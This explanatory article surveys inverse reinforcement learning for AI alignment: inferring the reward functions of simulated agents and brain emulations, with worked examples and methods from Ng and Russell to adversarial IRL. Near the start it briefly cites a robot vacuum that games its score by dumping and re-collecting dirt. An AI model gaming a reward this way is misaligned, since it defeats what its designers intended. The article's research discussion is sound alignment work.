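# Inferring the objective of a simulated agent and using it to align AI systems

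## What is being inferred, and from what kind of simulated agent?

AI alignment is the field of making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. One proposal starts with a simulated agent, which is an agent that runs in software. It could be a virtual animal, a model of a person or, in the most ambitious version, a simulated brain. Researchers would observe the agent's behavior, and perhaps its internal workings, infer the objective that explains its behavior, and build AI systems around that objective.

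Inferring an objective is attractive because people are bad at writing objectives by hand. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error using a numerical score, and a score that looks reasonable can easily reward the wrong behavior. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a point for each bit of dirt it picks up scores highest by dumping the dirt out and picking it up again.

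### The basic terms

Suppose a woman is cycling home from work. Her state at any moment includes the junction she has reached, the weather and how tired she is. Her possible actions include turning left and going straight on. Her policy is the rule she uses to choose an action in each state. A reward function gives a number to each state or action, and in the model, she tries to maximise the long-run total. Her reward function might subtract one point for each flat block she rides and three for each steep one.

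A discount factor, a number β between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off: a reward t steps away counts for β^t times its face value. The value function is the total future reward she expects from a given state. In the notation of Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, slightly simplified, it is

V(s) = E[ r₀ + β r₁ + β² r₂ + … ]

where r₀ is the reward for the next action, r₁ the reward for the one after that, and E stands for the average over chance events such as red lights. Suppose that at the last junction she can ride one steep block or go round the hill on three flat ones, and that β is 0.9. The steep block costs 3. The flat road costs 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, so the best policy takes the flat road. The value of the junction is then −2.71, although the reward for the next block is only −1. The same figure comes out one step at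 a time, as the reward for the next block plus β times the value of the place it leads to: −1 + 0.9 × (−1.9). This step-by-step form is Bellman's equation, and most algorithms in the field rest on it.

The planner is the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. A perfect planner would do the sums above, but a real cyclist's planner also includes habits and mistakes, such as misjudging a hill or forgetting that the bridge is closed. Two cyclists with the same reward function can therefore take different routes home.

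A loss function computes a number that training pushes down. That number can be the error of a weather forecast, or a reward with its sign reversed. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* proposes that evolution built many specialised loss functions (also called cost functions) into the brain, which train different parts of the cerebral cortex.

Reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a high reward. In chess, the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and programs have reached superhuman play by using that reward to learn from games against themselves. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward from observed behaviour. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed this problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave early methods for solving it.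 Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) trace IRL to a 1964 problem of Kalman's in control theory. Economists study much the same question under the name dynamic discrete choice.

Ng and Russell defined the task as extracting a reward function from observed, *optimal* behaviour, which amounts to assuming a perfect planner. As an article on AIhub explains, inferring a reward function from a policy always requires some assumption about how the reward function produces the policy.

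### Four kinds of simulated agent

Inverse reinforcement learning can use the behaviour of a living creature, but a simulation gives the experimenter more control. The experimenter can restart it from the same state repeatedly, present the simulated agent with choices too rare or dangerous to stage in life, and inspect the agent's internal workings at every step. How useful this is depends on the kind of simulation.

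- A trained program is an agent whose policy came out of machine learning. These exist in great numbers, the chess programs among them. Somebody wrote the reward function, so an experimenter can check an inferred reward against the real one. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) used simulated agents to try out its method on a task from neuroscience, catching fireflies in virtual reality.
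- A virtual animal joins a model nervous system to a model body in a simulated world. Partial ones exist. The open-science project OpenWorm, for example, is building the nematode *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and its simulated neural activity drives simulated muscles in the body wall.
- A statistical model of a person is software that researchers fit to records of what people chose, said or did, and that predicts what they would do next. Such models exist for narrow kinds of choice, such as which route a driver takes or which car a household buys.
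- A brain emulation is a simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. None exists for a human. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, judged that full biophysical simulation was "likely to be many years out", and noted that no mammal yet had the complete wiring diagram that researchers had published for the fly.

The trained program is the easiest to study and the least like a human being. The statistical model describes people but adds no new evidence about them, so an objective inferred from it can be no better than the records and assumptions used to fit the model. The virtual animal and the emulation are the least finished, but only they could reveal biological mechanisms that can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

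### Why the objective and not a copy of the behaviour

A good simulation of a person already acts like the person, so one could use it directly, or train an AI system to copy it, without inferring an objective. Copying is also simpler than inference, because imitation learning fits a rule to recorded pairs of states and actions and need not assume that the actions were good.

Copying an expert's recorded behavior runs into trouble in situations the records don't cover. In *Apprenticeship learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng gave the example of highway driving, where blindly following an expert's path would not work because the traffic is different each time. The expert's objective, however, carries over from one drive to the next.

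Ng and Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). The cyclist illustrates this. In a town with 1,000 junctions, a policy that accounts for the hour and five kinds of weather needs 1,000 × 24 × 5 = 120,000 entries for a single destination. Her reward function needs two numbers, the penalties for a flat block and a steep one. If the council closes a bridge, the policy's entries for the streets around it become wrong, but the two numbers remain correct, and she (or a computer) can use them to plan again.

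The reward function is so short partly because the rest of the information is in the map of the town and the planner. Reward functions for real tasks can be long. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is a model of route preferences for Google Maps, which improved route quality by 16 to 24% worldwide. Its reward function has 360 million parameters, which the developers estimated from 110 million trips. That is still shorter than a table giving the right turn at every junction for every destination, but it is too long for anyone to read and check.

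A reward function may also not always be the right form for an objective. Abbeel and Ng themselves called the primacy of reward functions a presupposition of reinforcement learning. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists as a dogma the "reward hypothesis", the claim that all goals can be thought of as maximising a reward signal. A cyclist who wants never to take the same road two days running has a clear goal, but no reward that depends only on the current junction and turn can express it. The modeller first has to add yesterday's route to the state.

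The larger hope is that an inferred objective will carry over to new situations and to more capable agents. Rawat and Rust give an economic example of carrying over to new situations. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past records could not show what a lower one would do. Economists inferred the preferences of Danish car owners from their behaviour under the high tax, then used them to simulate the market under other rates. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel left most citizens better off, raised total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

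Inferring a person's reward function appeals to people in alignment because they hope to build capable agents that use it. A copy of a person makes that person's mistakes, but an agent with the person's reward function and a better planner could find actions the person would welcome and had never thought of.

An inferred reward function may not transfer to a new environment, even if the agent's true reward function would. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of assumptions about the planner, behaviour in one environment leaves too much ambiguity about the reward function to guarantee the right policies in another environment where actions have different effects. The guarantee also fails when the discount factor changes, and in both cases even a small change is enough. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't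 establish how often transfer fails in practice.

### Reward, value and what a person endorses

The "objective" of a creature with a brain can mean at least three things. For a smoker who wants to quit, it could mean her brain's reward signal, which nicotine triggers. It could also mean her learned value function, which makes a cigarette packet or a friend with a lighter attractive to her before any nicotine arrives. Or it could mean the values she endorses on reflection, which include quitting. Someone who inferred her objective by counting the cigarettes she smokes would miss those values.

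A trained program's goals can also differ from the reward used to train it. A post on the blog TurnTrout argues that reward in deep reinforcement learning is better understood as something that shapes an agent than as a description of what the agent wants. On this view, a program rewarded for picking up rubbish learns to spot rubbish and go after it, but will not come to care primarily about the reward. If this is right, even complete knowledge of the training reward is not enough to determine what the trained agent wants.

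*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives the best-developed definition of the target for humans. Value learning means designing an AI system to learn what people want and act on it, instead of giving it a fixed goal. Sotala objected that nobody in the field had said what human values are. Researchers usually substitute a ranking of options inferred from a person's choices, which treats the person as a black box. For example, in one test, children are told that they will get the treats on whichever tray they do not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get the two on the other. A preference model based only on these choices would rank fewer treats above more.

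A black box is also no help when the world changes. American law once gave landowners unlimited rights to the space above their land. After aeroplanes were invented, Congress and the Supreme Court cut those rights back. This made sense because the change took away little of what landowners had cared about. Judging that requires knowing why they valued the old rights.

Sotala's alternative defines human values as "mental representations that encode the brain's value function". Sotala argues that a learner cannot store a separate value for every situation it might meet, so it uses concepts to group situations with similar prospects of reward. The brain then attaches a pleasant or unpleasant feeling to each concept, and this feeling encodes the concept's value. The feeling changes with circumstances, as a value function should. For example, rats that normally dislike very salty water begin to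 want it when they are short of salt, even before they have tasted it in that condition. The feeling also spreads backwards from an event to whatever tends to precede it. A person who fears snakes and turns down trips to the zoo may become anxious about zoos, and later about any occasion when someone might suggest going to one.

Sotala's framework centres on the learned value function and accounts less well for what people endorse on reflection. Sotala can model an addict's wish to quit as a bad feeling attached to the idea of being a drug user, but grants that the framework does not fully explain why people act against such wishes. It gives more weight to what people like than to what they merely crave, a choice Sotala calls a preliminary conjecture. Reflection may not settle what a person values either, since the order in which someone thinks through a set of dilemmas can affect their conclusions.

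### Where the proposal comes from

Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, proposed a research agenda covering both simulated organisms and human values. The bottom-up half was a series of realistic simulations, from the worm to the fruit fly (about 100,000 neurons) and the zebrafish (about 10 million). The top-down half tried to ground the goals of AI systems in neuropsychology, the study of how mental functions depend on brain structure. For this half, they suggested sorting human values into emotional systems common to all mammals (play, grief, fear, rage, seeking, lust and care), specifically human elaborations of these such as gift-giving and group loyalty, and the products of deliberation and culture. An AI system that started with this outline might need fewer examples to learn the rest, and so make fewer harmful errors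 while learning.

The two halves were loosely linked. Sarma and colleagues proposed putting virtual animals through the tests that safety researchers devise for AI agents, for instance to see how proneness to addiction varies between species. They mainly asked the two research communities to talk to each other, and they did not propose fitting a reward function to a virtual worm.

The 2024 roadmap by Mineault and colleagues has a chapter on inferring the brain's loss functions. They describe a learning system by its architecture, learning rules and loss functions. The architecture and learning rules can depend heavily on whether the system is made of neurons or silicon, but the same loss function can be used in both. To find the brain's loss functions, they consider training artificial networks on various objectives to see which networks come to resemble brain activity, inferring rewards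 from behaviour and from the brain's reward circuits, and cataloguing drives that evolved long ago. They want to screen human reward functions and leave out the parts behind aggression and power-seeking, and they add that the right values for an AI system may differ from human ones. They propose virtual animals and detailed brain models separately, in other chapters.

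## How is a reward function fitted to observed behaviour?

Most methods for fitting a reward function start with a guess at the reward, compute what an agent with that reward would do, compare that with what the observed agent did, then adjust the guess and repeat. They differ in their assumptions about how the agent turns rewards into actions, and in what they return, which can be one reward function, a set of them, a probability for each, or only a policy.

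### A forager with two choices

A simulated forager starts each trial at A. It can go to C, which gives an immediate reward of 1, or to B, which gives no reward but is followed by a reward of 2 on the next move. With a discount factor of 0.9, going to C is worth 1 and going to B is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. A perfect planner would go to B every time.

Few real agents are that consistent, so many methods assume a softmax rule instead. The agent picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(αQ), where Q is the value of the option and α is the agent's sensitivity to differences in value. At α = 0 the forager chooses at random, and at a very high α it behaves like a perfect planner. At α = 1,

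P(B) = e^1.8 / (e^1.8 + e^1) = 6.05 / (6.05 + 2.72) = 0.69

so the forager goes to B 69% of the time.

Suppose an observer knows the layout but not the payoffs, and sees the forager choose B 690 times in 1,000. The ratio of B choices to C choices is 690/310, or 2.23, and its natural logarithm, the log-odds, is 0.80. Under the softmax rule, the log-odds equal α times the difference in value. If the observer assumes that α is 1, it infers that B is worth 0.80 more than C, which is correct. If it assumes that α is 2, it infers a difference of only 0.40. More trials of the same choice can't show which assumption is right, because doubling α and halving the difference in value leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

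Inferring payoffs from a difference in value requires further assumptions. If the observer knows that C pays 1 and that the discount factor is 0.9, a difference of 0.80 implies that the move after B pays 2. If the observer instead assumes a discount factor of 0.8, the inferred payoff is 2.25. If the observer keeps 0.9 but assumes a sensitivity of 2, it is 1.56. These errors are larger than those due to chance after 1,000 trials, when the 95% confidence interval for the log-odds is about 0.67 to 0.93.

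### The linear programme and feature matching

The earliest of these methods in machine learning assumed that the agent plans perfectly, rather than choosing by a softmax. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* first described every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. In each state, the agent's action must lead to at least as much future value as any other action. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this condition from Bellman's equation. For a fixed policy, values are weighted sums of rewards, so each comparison between actions is a linear inequality in the rewards. If b is the reward after B and c the reward at C, a forager that always goes to B gives just one inequality, 0.9b ≥ c.

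Infinitely many payoffs satisfy this condition, including zero for both. Ng and Russell therefore choose the reward function that maximises the total margin by which the observed actions beat the next-best ones, minus a penalty on the size of the rewards. The penalty favours simple reward functions, in which most states have a reward of zero. Since the objective and constraints are linear, this is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently.

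In the forager example, the result depends heavily on that preference. If the payoffs can range from −2 to 2 and the penalty is light, the widest margin comes from b = 2 and c = −2. This solution correctly reflects the forager's preference for B, but it makes the food at C a punishment because this widens the margin. With a penalty weight above 1, both payoffs shrink to zero.

That version requires the agent's complete policy, but an observer usually has only a record of some trips. For this case, Ng and Russell replaced the table of rewards with a weighted sum of features, as The Gradient explains. A feature is a measurable property of a state, such as whether a block is steep. The task is then to find one weight per feature, however many states there are.

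Abbeel and Ng used the same kind of reward but no longer aimed to find the true weights. Instead, they worked with feature expectations, the average discounted total of each feature that a policy collects. The cyclist's flat road round the hill, for example, collects 2.71 units of "flat" and none of "steep". A policy's value is the sum of its feature expectations, each multiplied by its weight. So two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value whatever the weights are, including the unknown true weights.

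Their algorithm looks for a policy that matches the expert's feature expectations:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is below a chosen tolerance, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

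Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds, and that the number of demonstrations it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of features. Their result still holds if the expert makes mistakes. If the features don't capture the true reward exactly, performance falls in proportion to the part they miss.

The algorithm returns a set of policies and the probability of using each. For the forager that picks B 69% of the time, it would return "always B" and "always C", with a 69% chance of using "always B" in each trial. This reproduces the forager's average results. But Abbeel and Ng say that the reward weights from the last round need not match the expert's, so the method is good for imitation but much less useful for learning the objective itself.

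### Maximum entropy

Feature matching also leaves a choice open, because many different mixtures of policies can have the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a rule for choosing. Of all the probability distributions over paths that match the observed features, take the one with the highest entropy, which is the most spread out. It expresses no preference between paths beyond what the features require. In a world without chance events, the distribution has a simple form:

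P(path) = e^(θ·f) / Z(θ)

Here f is the list of feature totals along the path, θ is the list of weights, and θ·f is the path's total reward. Dividing by Z(θ), the sum of e^(θ·f) over all possible paths, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path with one more unit of reward than another is e (about 2.72) times as likely.

To fit the weights, the method maximises the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the observed paths. The average log-likelihood is θ·f̄ − log Z(θ), where f̄ is the average of the observed feature totals. The derivative of log Z(θ) is the average feature total that the model itself predicts. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, is therefore

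gradient = observed feature totals − expected feature totals

The fitting procedure raises the reward function's weight on an item if the agent collects more of it than the model predicts, and lowers the weight if the agent collects less. Fitting ends when the predicted and observed amounts match.

If discounted food is the only feature in the forager example, the path through C has a total of 1 and the path through B has a total of 1.8. A forager that picks B 69% of the time collects 0.69 × 1.8 + 0.31 × 1 = 1.55 on average. With a weight of 0, the model predicts random choice and an average of 1.40, so the gradient is +0.15 and the weight should rise. With a weight of 2, it predicts that the forager picks B 83% of the time and collects 1.67 on average, so the gradient is −0.11 and the weight should fall. With a weight of 1, the predicted average is 1.55 and the gradient is zero. The log-likelihood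 has a single peak in this example, so any sensible hill-climbing procedure reaches the same weight.

A real problem has too many paths to list. With two possible turns at each of 50 junctions, there are more than 10^15 routes. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by sweeping through the states twice. The backward sweep starts at the destination and computes, for each state, the total weight of all paths from there to the destination. Ratios of these sums give the probability of each action. The forward sweep starts at the origin and uses those probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying each state's expected visits by its features and summing over states gives the expected feature totals used in the gradient.

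The researchers tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS units recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving over 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and the model had 22 features, such as miles of each type of road and numbers of left and right turns. Given only the start and end of a new trip, the fitted model predicted a route that shared 79% of its distance with the driver's real one, compared with 72% for a model that assumed the fastest route. It got at least 90% of the route right on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest-route model. The researchers could also interpret the weights by converting them into seconds. For example, each additional road segment counted as an extra 1.4 seconds, whatever its length.

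When actions have random results, the 2008 version approximates by assuming that chance has only a limited effect on behaviour. A later version, maximum causal entropy, handles chance properly by letting the agent's choices depend only on what has already happened.

### Which softmax?

The maximum-entropy model applies a softmax to whole paths, whereas the forager's rule applied one to single actions, so the two can give different probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. If drivers choose at each junction according to the best route available from there, the separate route gets 50% of the traffic and the other two get 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third.

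The first kind of driver values a junction by its best continuation, while the maximum-entropy driver values it by the logarithm of the sum of e^(value) over all continuations, so a junction with more good options gets a higher value. Rawat and Rust call the step-by-step version of this rule the soft Bellman equation.

Suppose the forager finds two patches beyond B, each with a reward of 2. Under the first rule, B is still worth 1.8 and the forager still picks it 69% of the time. Under the soft rule, B is worth 0.9 × (2 + log 2) = 2.42, and the forager picks it 81% of the time. An observer who saw 69% and applied the soft rule would conclude that each patch had a reward of only 1.31. A researcher therefore has to decide which rule the agent follows before fitting a reward function.

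### The same model in economics

In dynamic discrete choice, economists derived the soft rule from a different assumption, that the agent always picks the best option but knows things the observer doesn't. Perhaps the forager has seen a fox near B today. The economist represents this private knowledge as a random bonus or penalty, called a shock, added to each option on each occasion. Rawat and Rust trace the key step to Rust's 1987 work: if the shocks follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the agent's choices look exactly like a softmax to the observer. Larger shocks make the agent appear less sensitive.

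Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this model is the same as the causal form of maximum-entropy IRL. When the shocks and the entropy are on matching scales, a given reward function leads to the same policy and the same distribution of observed behaviour in both, so no amount of choice data can distinguish them.

Their interpretations still differ. In the economists' version, the 31% of trips to C were the right choice on those days, given what the forager knew. In the machine-learning version, the forager either gets a bonus for being unpredictable or simply chooses noisily. The difference matters in practice, because an assistant that believed the trips to C were noise would stop them. Rawat and Rust object to the bonus because they see no clear reason why anyone would care about the entropy of their own policy.

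Economists also developed their own ways of computing the fit. The nested fixed-point algorithm has an outer loop that tries out reward parameters and an inner loop that solves the soft Bellman equation for each trial. The usual method for the inner loop takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of the number of states, so a thousand states can require around a billion operations per step. Hotz and Miller found a shortcut in 1993. Their method first estimates from the data how often the agent takes each action in each state. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, those frequencies make it possible to do the heavy calculation once, at the start, instead of at every trial. However, errors in the estimated frequencies carry over into the reward. Rawat and Rust also describe a 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray that avoids the inner loop, with reported speed-ups of up to a thousandfold.

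Machine-learning researchers mostly fit a reward to produce an agent that performs well, while economists fit one to predict how people would respond to a new tax or a closed road. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of travel research, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that "matching observed paths is not the same as recovering preferences". If a road was closed during data collection and the map didn't show it, a flexible reward function will represent the lack of traffic as a dislike of that road. The model will fit the records but mispredict what happens when the road opens. Tran and colleagues found good evidence that these methods work for planning routes on large networks, but little evidence from real interventions or from applying a learned reward to another network.

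### A probability for every reward function

The methods above return a single reward function even when the data barely support it. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), instead compute how probable each reward function is. They start with a prior, the probability of each reward function before any behaviour is observed. They multiply it by the likelihood of the observed actions under that reward function, which they calculate with a softmax over the available actions, valuing each by its best continuation. Rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the posterior distribution.

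A posterior is most useful compared with a single estimate when there is little data. Suppose an observer assumes a sensitivity of 1 and sees the forager choose B over C in 7 of 10 trials. The best single estimate of the value difference is 0.85, about the same as if the forager had chosen B in 690 of 1,000 trials. But if the observer initially treats all possible differences as equally likely, the posterior after 10 trials gives a 9% chance that the forager values C more than B. After the 1,000 trials, that chance is practically zero.

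The prior can also include outside knowledge. If most states probably have no reward, the prior can concentrate near zero. If the agent is heading for a goal, the prior can favour a few high rewards among many low ones. In simulated adventure games, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior that linked the rewards of similar states. They reasoned that whether a door is locked stops mattering once the player has the treasure.

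Computing the whole posterior is usually impossible, so an algorithm called PolicyWalk samples from it. PolicyWalk starts at a random reward function, proposes a small change and computes the ratio of the new reward function's probability to the old one's. It accepts the change if the new reward function is more probable, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio. Over many steps, it visits each region of reward functions in proportion to that region's posterior probability. To save time, it keeps track of the best policy for the current reward function and adjusts that policy only slightly when a change of reward alters it.

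Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the lowest expected loss under the posterior is the one that is best for the average reward function in the environment where the policy will run. Someone acting on the posterior therefore does not need to pick the most probable reward function.

The two simulated agents used to test the Bayesian method were deliberately imperfect. One was a learning program stopped before it reached the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. In random environments of 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's method.

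The Bayesian view also explains how the older methods relate to each other. Ramachandran and Amir showed that, for an optimal expert whose whole policy is known, Ng and Russell's method returns the most probable reward under a particular prior with a sharp peak at zero. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to most of the earlier algorithms, whose margins and penalties amount to different priors and likelihoods in this framework.

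### Adversarial methods for large problems

As problems grow, it becomes impractical for a person to think of the features and for the algorithm to solve a planning problem for each guess at the reward. An environment with ten variables that each take ten values already has ten billion states.

*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaces the weighted sum of hand-picked features with a neural network that takes in a description of a state and outputs its reward. The training signal is still the observed value minus the expected one, but it now compares visits to each state, so training raises a state's reward if the agent visits it more often than the model predicts. The resulting reward function can't be read as a short list of weights.

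Adversarial methods deal with the planning. They set up a contest between a reward function and a policy:

min over rewards, max over policies: (policy's reward − demonstrator's reward + entropy bonus)

The algorithm trains the policy to get as much reward as possible under the current reward function. It then adjusts the reward function so that the demonstrator's behaviour scores higher than the policy's, and repeats both steps. With the forager, the first reward function might give B and C the same reward, so the policy picks each half the time. The demonstrator picks B more often, so the algorithm raises the reward for B, and the policy starts to pick B more often too. The process settles when the policy picks B 69% of the time. The policy and the reward function need to improve only a little in each round, so the algorithm never has to solve the full planning problem from scratch.

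Kang derives the objectives that several modern versions optimise. Generative adversarial imitation learning (Ho and Ermon, 2016) trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the policy's, and rewards the policy when its pairs are classified as the demonstrator's. The method returns a policy, and once the classifier can no longer distinguish the two, it holds little information about what the demonstrator wanted. Adversarial IRL (Fu and colleagues, 2017) structures the classifier so that a reusable reward function remains after training. IQ-Learn (Garg and colleagues, 2021) avoids adversarial training by learning a single function for the value of each action, from which both a policy and a reward follow.

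Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) proved in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the contest and Ziebart's likelihood have the same solution given unlimited data, although they look very different. With limited data, they still agree if an action taken in a given state always has the same result. If chance affects the results, the two can differ. The contest then has the advantage of being convex, so an algorithm can't get stuck on a solution that is only locally best, as it can with the likelihood.

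### What a simulator adds

The control that a simulation gives an experimenter helps with the fitting in several ways.

All these methods require knowing, or at least sampling, what each action leads to. With field data, researchers have to estimate this, and their errors affect the inferred reward. In a simulated world, they can read the probabilities from the code or run any action from any state as often as they like, which statisticians call "access to a generative model". This access doesn't reveal what the agent *believes* will happen. Economists commonly assume that beliefs match the true probabilities, and researchers studying a simulated agent have to assume the same or look inside the agent. Occasionally, researchers can assume the reward and infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust mention a 2025 study of professional tennis players that took the reward as obvious, 1 for winning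 the game and 0 for losing it, and inferred the servers' beliefs about their chances.

Resets help because the methods assume that the agent's policy doesn't change. Over 1,000 trials, a living forager would learn, tire and fill up with food, but an experimenter can restore a simulated forager to the same saved state before each trial. This keeps its policy fixed and makes the trials independent.

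Simulated trials are also easy to run in large numbers. With a million of them, the standard error on the forager's log-odds falls from 0.07 to about 0.002. But the extra trials would not correct a wrongly assumed sensitivity, which would still halve or double the answer.

The experimenter can fix that by choosing the tests. Suppose the experimenter can vary the amount of food at C, and the forager values food in proportion to its amount. With 1 unit at C, the forager picks B 69% of the time, for log-odds of 0.80. With no food at C, it picks B 86% of the time, for log-odds of 1.80. Removing one unit raises the log-odds by 1, so the sensitivity is 1, not 2. The experimenter could also raise the amount at C whenever the forager picks B and lower it whenever the forager picks C. The amount will hover around 1.8 units, where the forager picks each option half the time. That amount is the value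 of B measured in food, and it is the same at any sensitivity above zero.

Well-chosen tests also need fewer trials. The information in a choice between two options is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking the first, so it is highest when the agent is equally likely to pick either. If B were worth 5 more than C, the forager would pick B 99.3% of the time, and 1,000 trials would give no more information about the difference than 27 trials with equally valued options.

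In a larger problem, an experimenter can use the Bayesian posterior to find good tests. They sample reward functions that are still plausible, compute what the agent would do under each one in every available test, and run the test where these predictions differ most. The result rules out some of the sampled functions, and the experimenter repeats the process. The best test may well start in a state the agent normally avoids. For example, if a forager never goes near a fox's den, its behaviour doesn't show how much food would tempt it there, but an experimenter can place a simulated forager at the entrance and find out.

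### How much data is enough?

Until recently, the general guarantees for how well a fitted reward function reproduces the agent's behaviour improved only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving the error bound took four times the data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a faster rate for rewards that are weighted sums of features. With n demonstrated paths, both the excess error in predicted behaviour and the squared error in the weights shrink in proportion to 1/n, so doubling the data halves both. The squared standard error on the forager's log-odds, 1/(0.214n), also halves when n doubles.

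They also proved that no method can do much better in a world without chance events, if the agent fits the model. For worlds with chance events, nobody has yet found a method that needs as little data as possible and is also practical to compute.

The paper is purely theoretical, and its guarantee measures errors in the weights by how much they affect behaviour, so a weight that rarely influences the agent's choices could still be far off. The guarantee also holds when the agent doesn't fit the model, but the estimates then converge on the best-fitting reward function available, which may not be the agent's own.

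Copying behaviour directly can achieve the same rate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour conclude that, ignoring the computation required, IRL is the better choice when the reward is simple but the policy is hard to describe, and copying is better when the policy is simpler. The cyclist fits the first case because her reward has two penalties while her policy needs a table of 120,000 entries.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) analyses a two-step procedure similar to Hotz and Miller's. The procedure first fits the agent's policy, then solves for a reward function that would produce that policy, using a least-squares rule to choose among the many that fit equally well. The paper's error bounds apply to one long, unbroken record of behaviour in which each observation depends on the last, as is usual for a living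 animal or a simulation that nobody resets. The bounds describe how close the estimate comes to the reward function the rule would choose with perfect data. That choice is a mathematical convention, so the reward function is not necessarily the agent's actual objective.

### Learning from demonstrators who make mistakes

The softmax treats errors as random and makes those that lose a lot of reward rare, but many real demonstrators make systematic errors. Methods based on likelihood tend to assign a high reward to whatever demonstrators do often, so they can misidentify a common bad habit as a preference.

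*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no model of how errors arise. For each demonstrator, the researcher specifies only an upper limit on how far the demonstrator's total reward falls short of the best possible. The method keeps every reward function that satisfies these limits for all the demonstrators. Each limit is a linear constraint, so the method descends from Ng and Russell's linear programme.

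The forager that picks B 69% of the time earns 1.55 on average, which is 0.25 below the best possible 1.80. Suppose the researcher declares that the forager's average shortfall is at most 0.25. If B is the better option, the forager loses the difference in value on 31% of its trials, so B can be better by at most 0.81. If C is better, it loses the difference on 69% of its trials, so C can be better by at most 0.36. A second forager that picks B 95% of the time, with the same declared limit, lowers the 0.36 to 0.26. The possible differences therefore range from C being better by 0.26 to B being better by 0.81. This range includes the true difference of 0.80, and the calculation requires no assumption about sensitivity.

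Kim and colleagues proved that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set of possible reward functions. The set can shrink to the right one even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as their behaviour varies enough that, under each wrong reward function, at least one of them does worse than the declared limit allows. They also constructed cases in which their error bound can be made arbitrarily small, while a maximum-entropy method and a method based on ranking the demonstrators both stay wrong by a fixed amount. Their experiments, on a simulated grid and on fine-tuning a language model, agreed with the theory.

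If the declared limits are too generous, the set of possible reward functions stays wide, but even one limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward function. For example, if the researcher had declared a limit of 0.10 for the first forager, the largest possible advantage for B would have been 0.32, below the true value of 0.80.

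## Which different objectives produce the same behaviour?

Suppose an observer has an unlimited record of the forager's choices and knows that its planner is a softmax with a sensitivity of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. The observer still can't work out the forager's reward function, because many reward functions produce the same choices. Researchers call a reward function identifiable if the available data can single it out, and partially identifiable if the data can only narrow it down to a family of functions.

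Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out these families for several planners and kinds of data. They point out that ambiguity is harmful only if members of the family lead to different results in the intended use. Any member will reproduce the forager's behaviour in the same surroundings, but the choice can matter a lot when the observer wants to predict the forager's behaviour elsewhere or act on its behalf.

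### Zero rewards, scale and unvisited states

If every reward is zero, every policy is equally good, so a reward function of all zeros fits anything a perfect planner does. A reward function that gives 1 for the action the agent takes in each state and 0 for every other action also fits.

A softmax agent's behaviour reveals more about its rewards than a perfect planner's does. If all the rewards were zero, the forager would pick B half the time, so the observed 69% rules out that possibility. Skalse and colleagues proved that a smaller set of reward functions fits a softmax agent than fits a perfect planner. An agent's mistakes can therefore reveal something about how strong its preferences are, but only if the observer knows how the agent makes mistakes.

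If the sensitivity is unknown, so is the scale of the rewards. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) estimates rewards and choice noise together in two-player games, but it has to fix the overall size of the reward parameters in advance by convention, so the data determine only the proportions between rewards.

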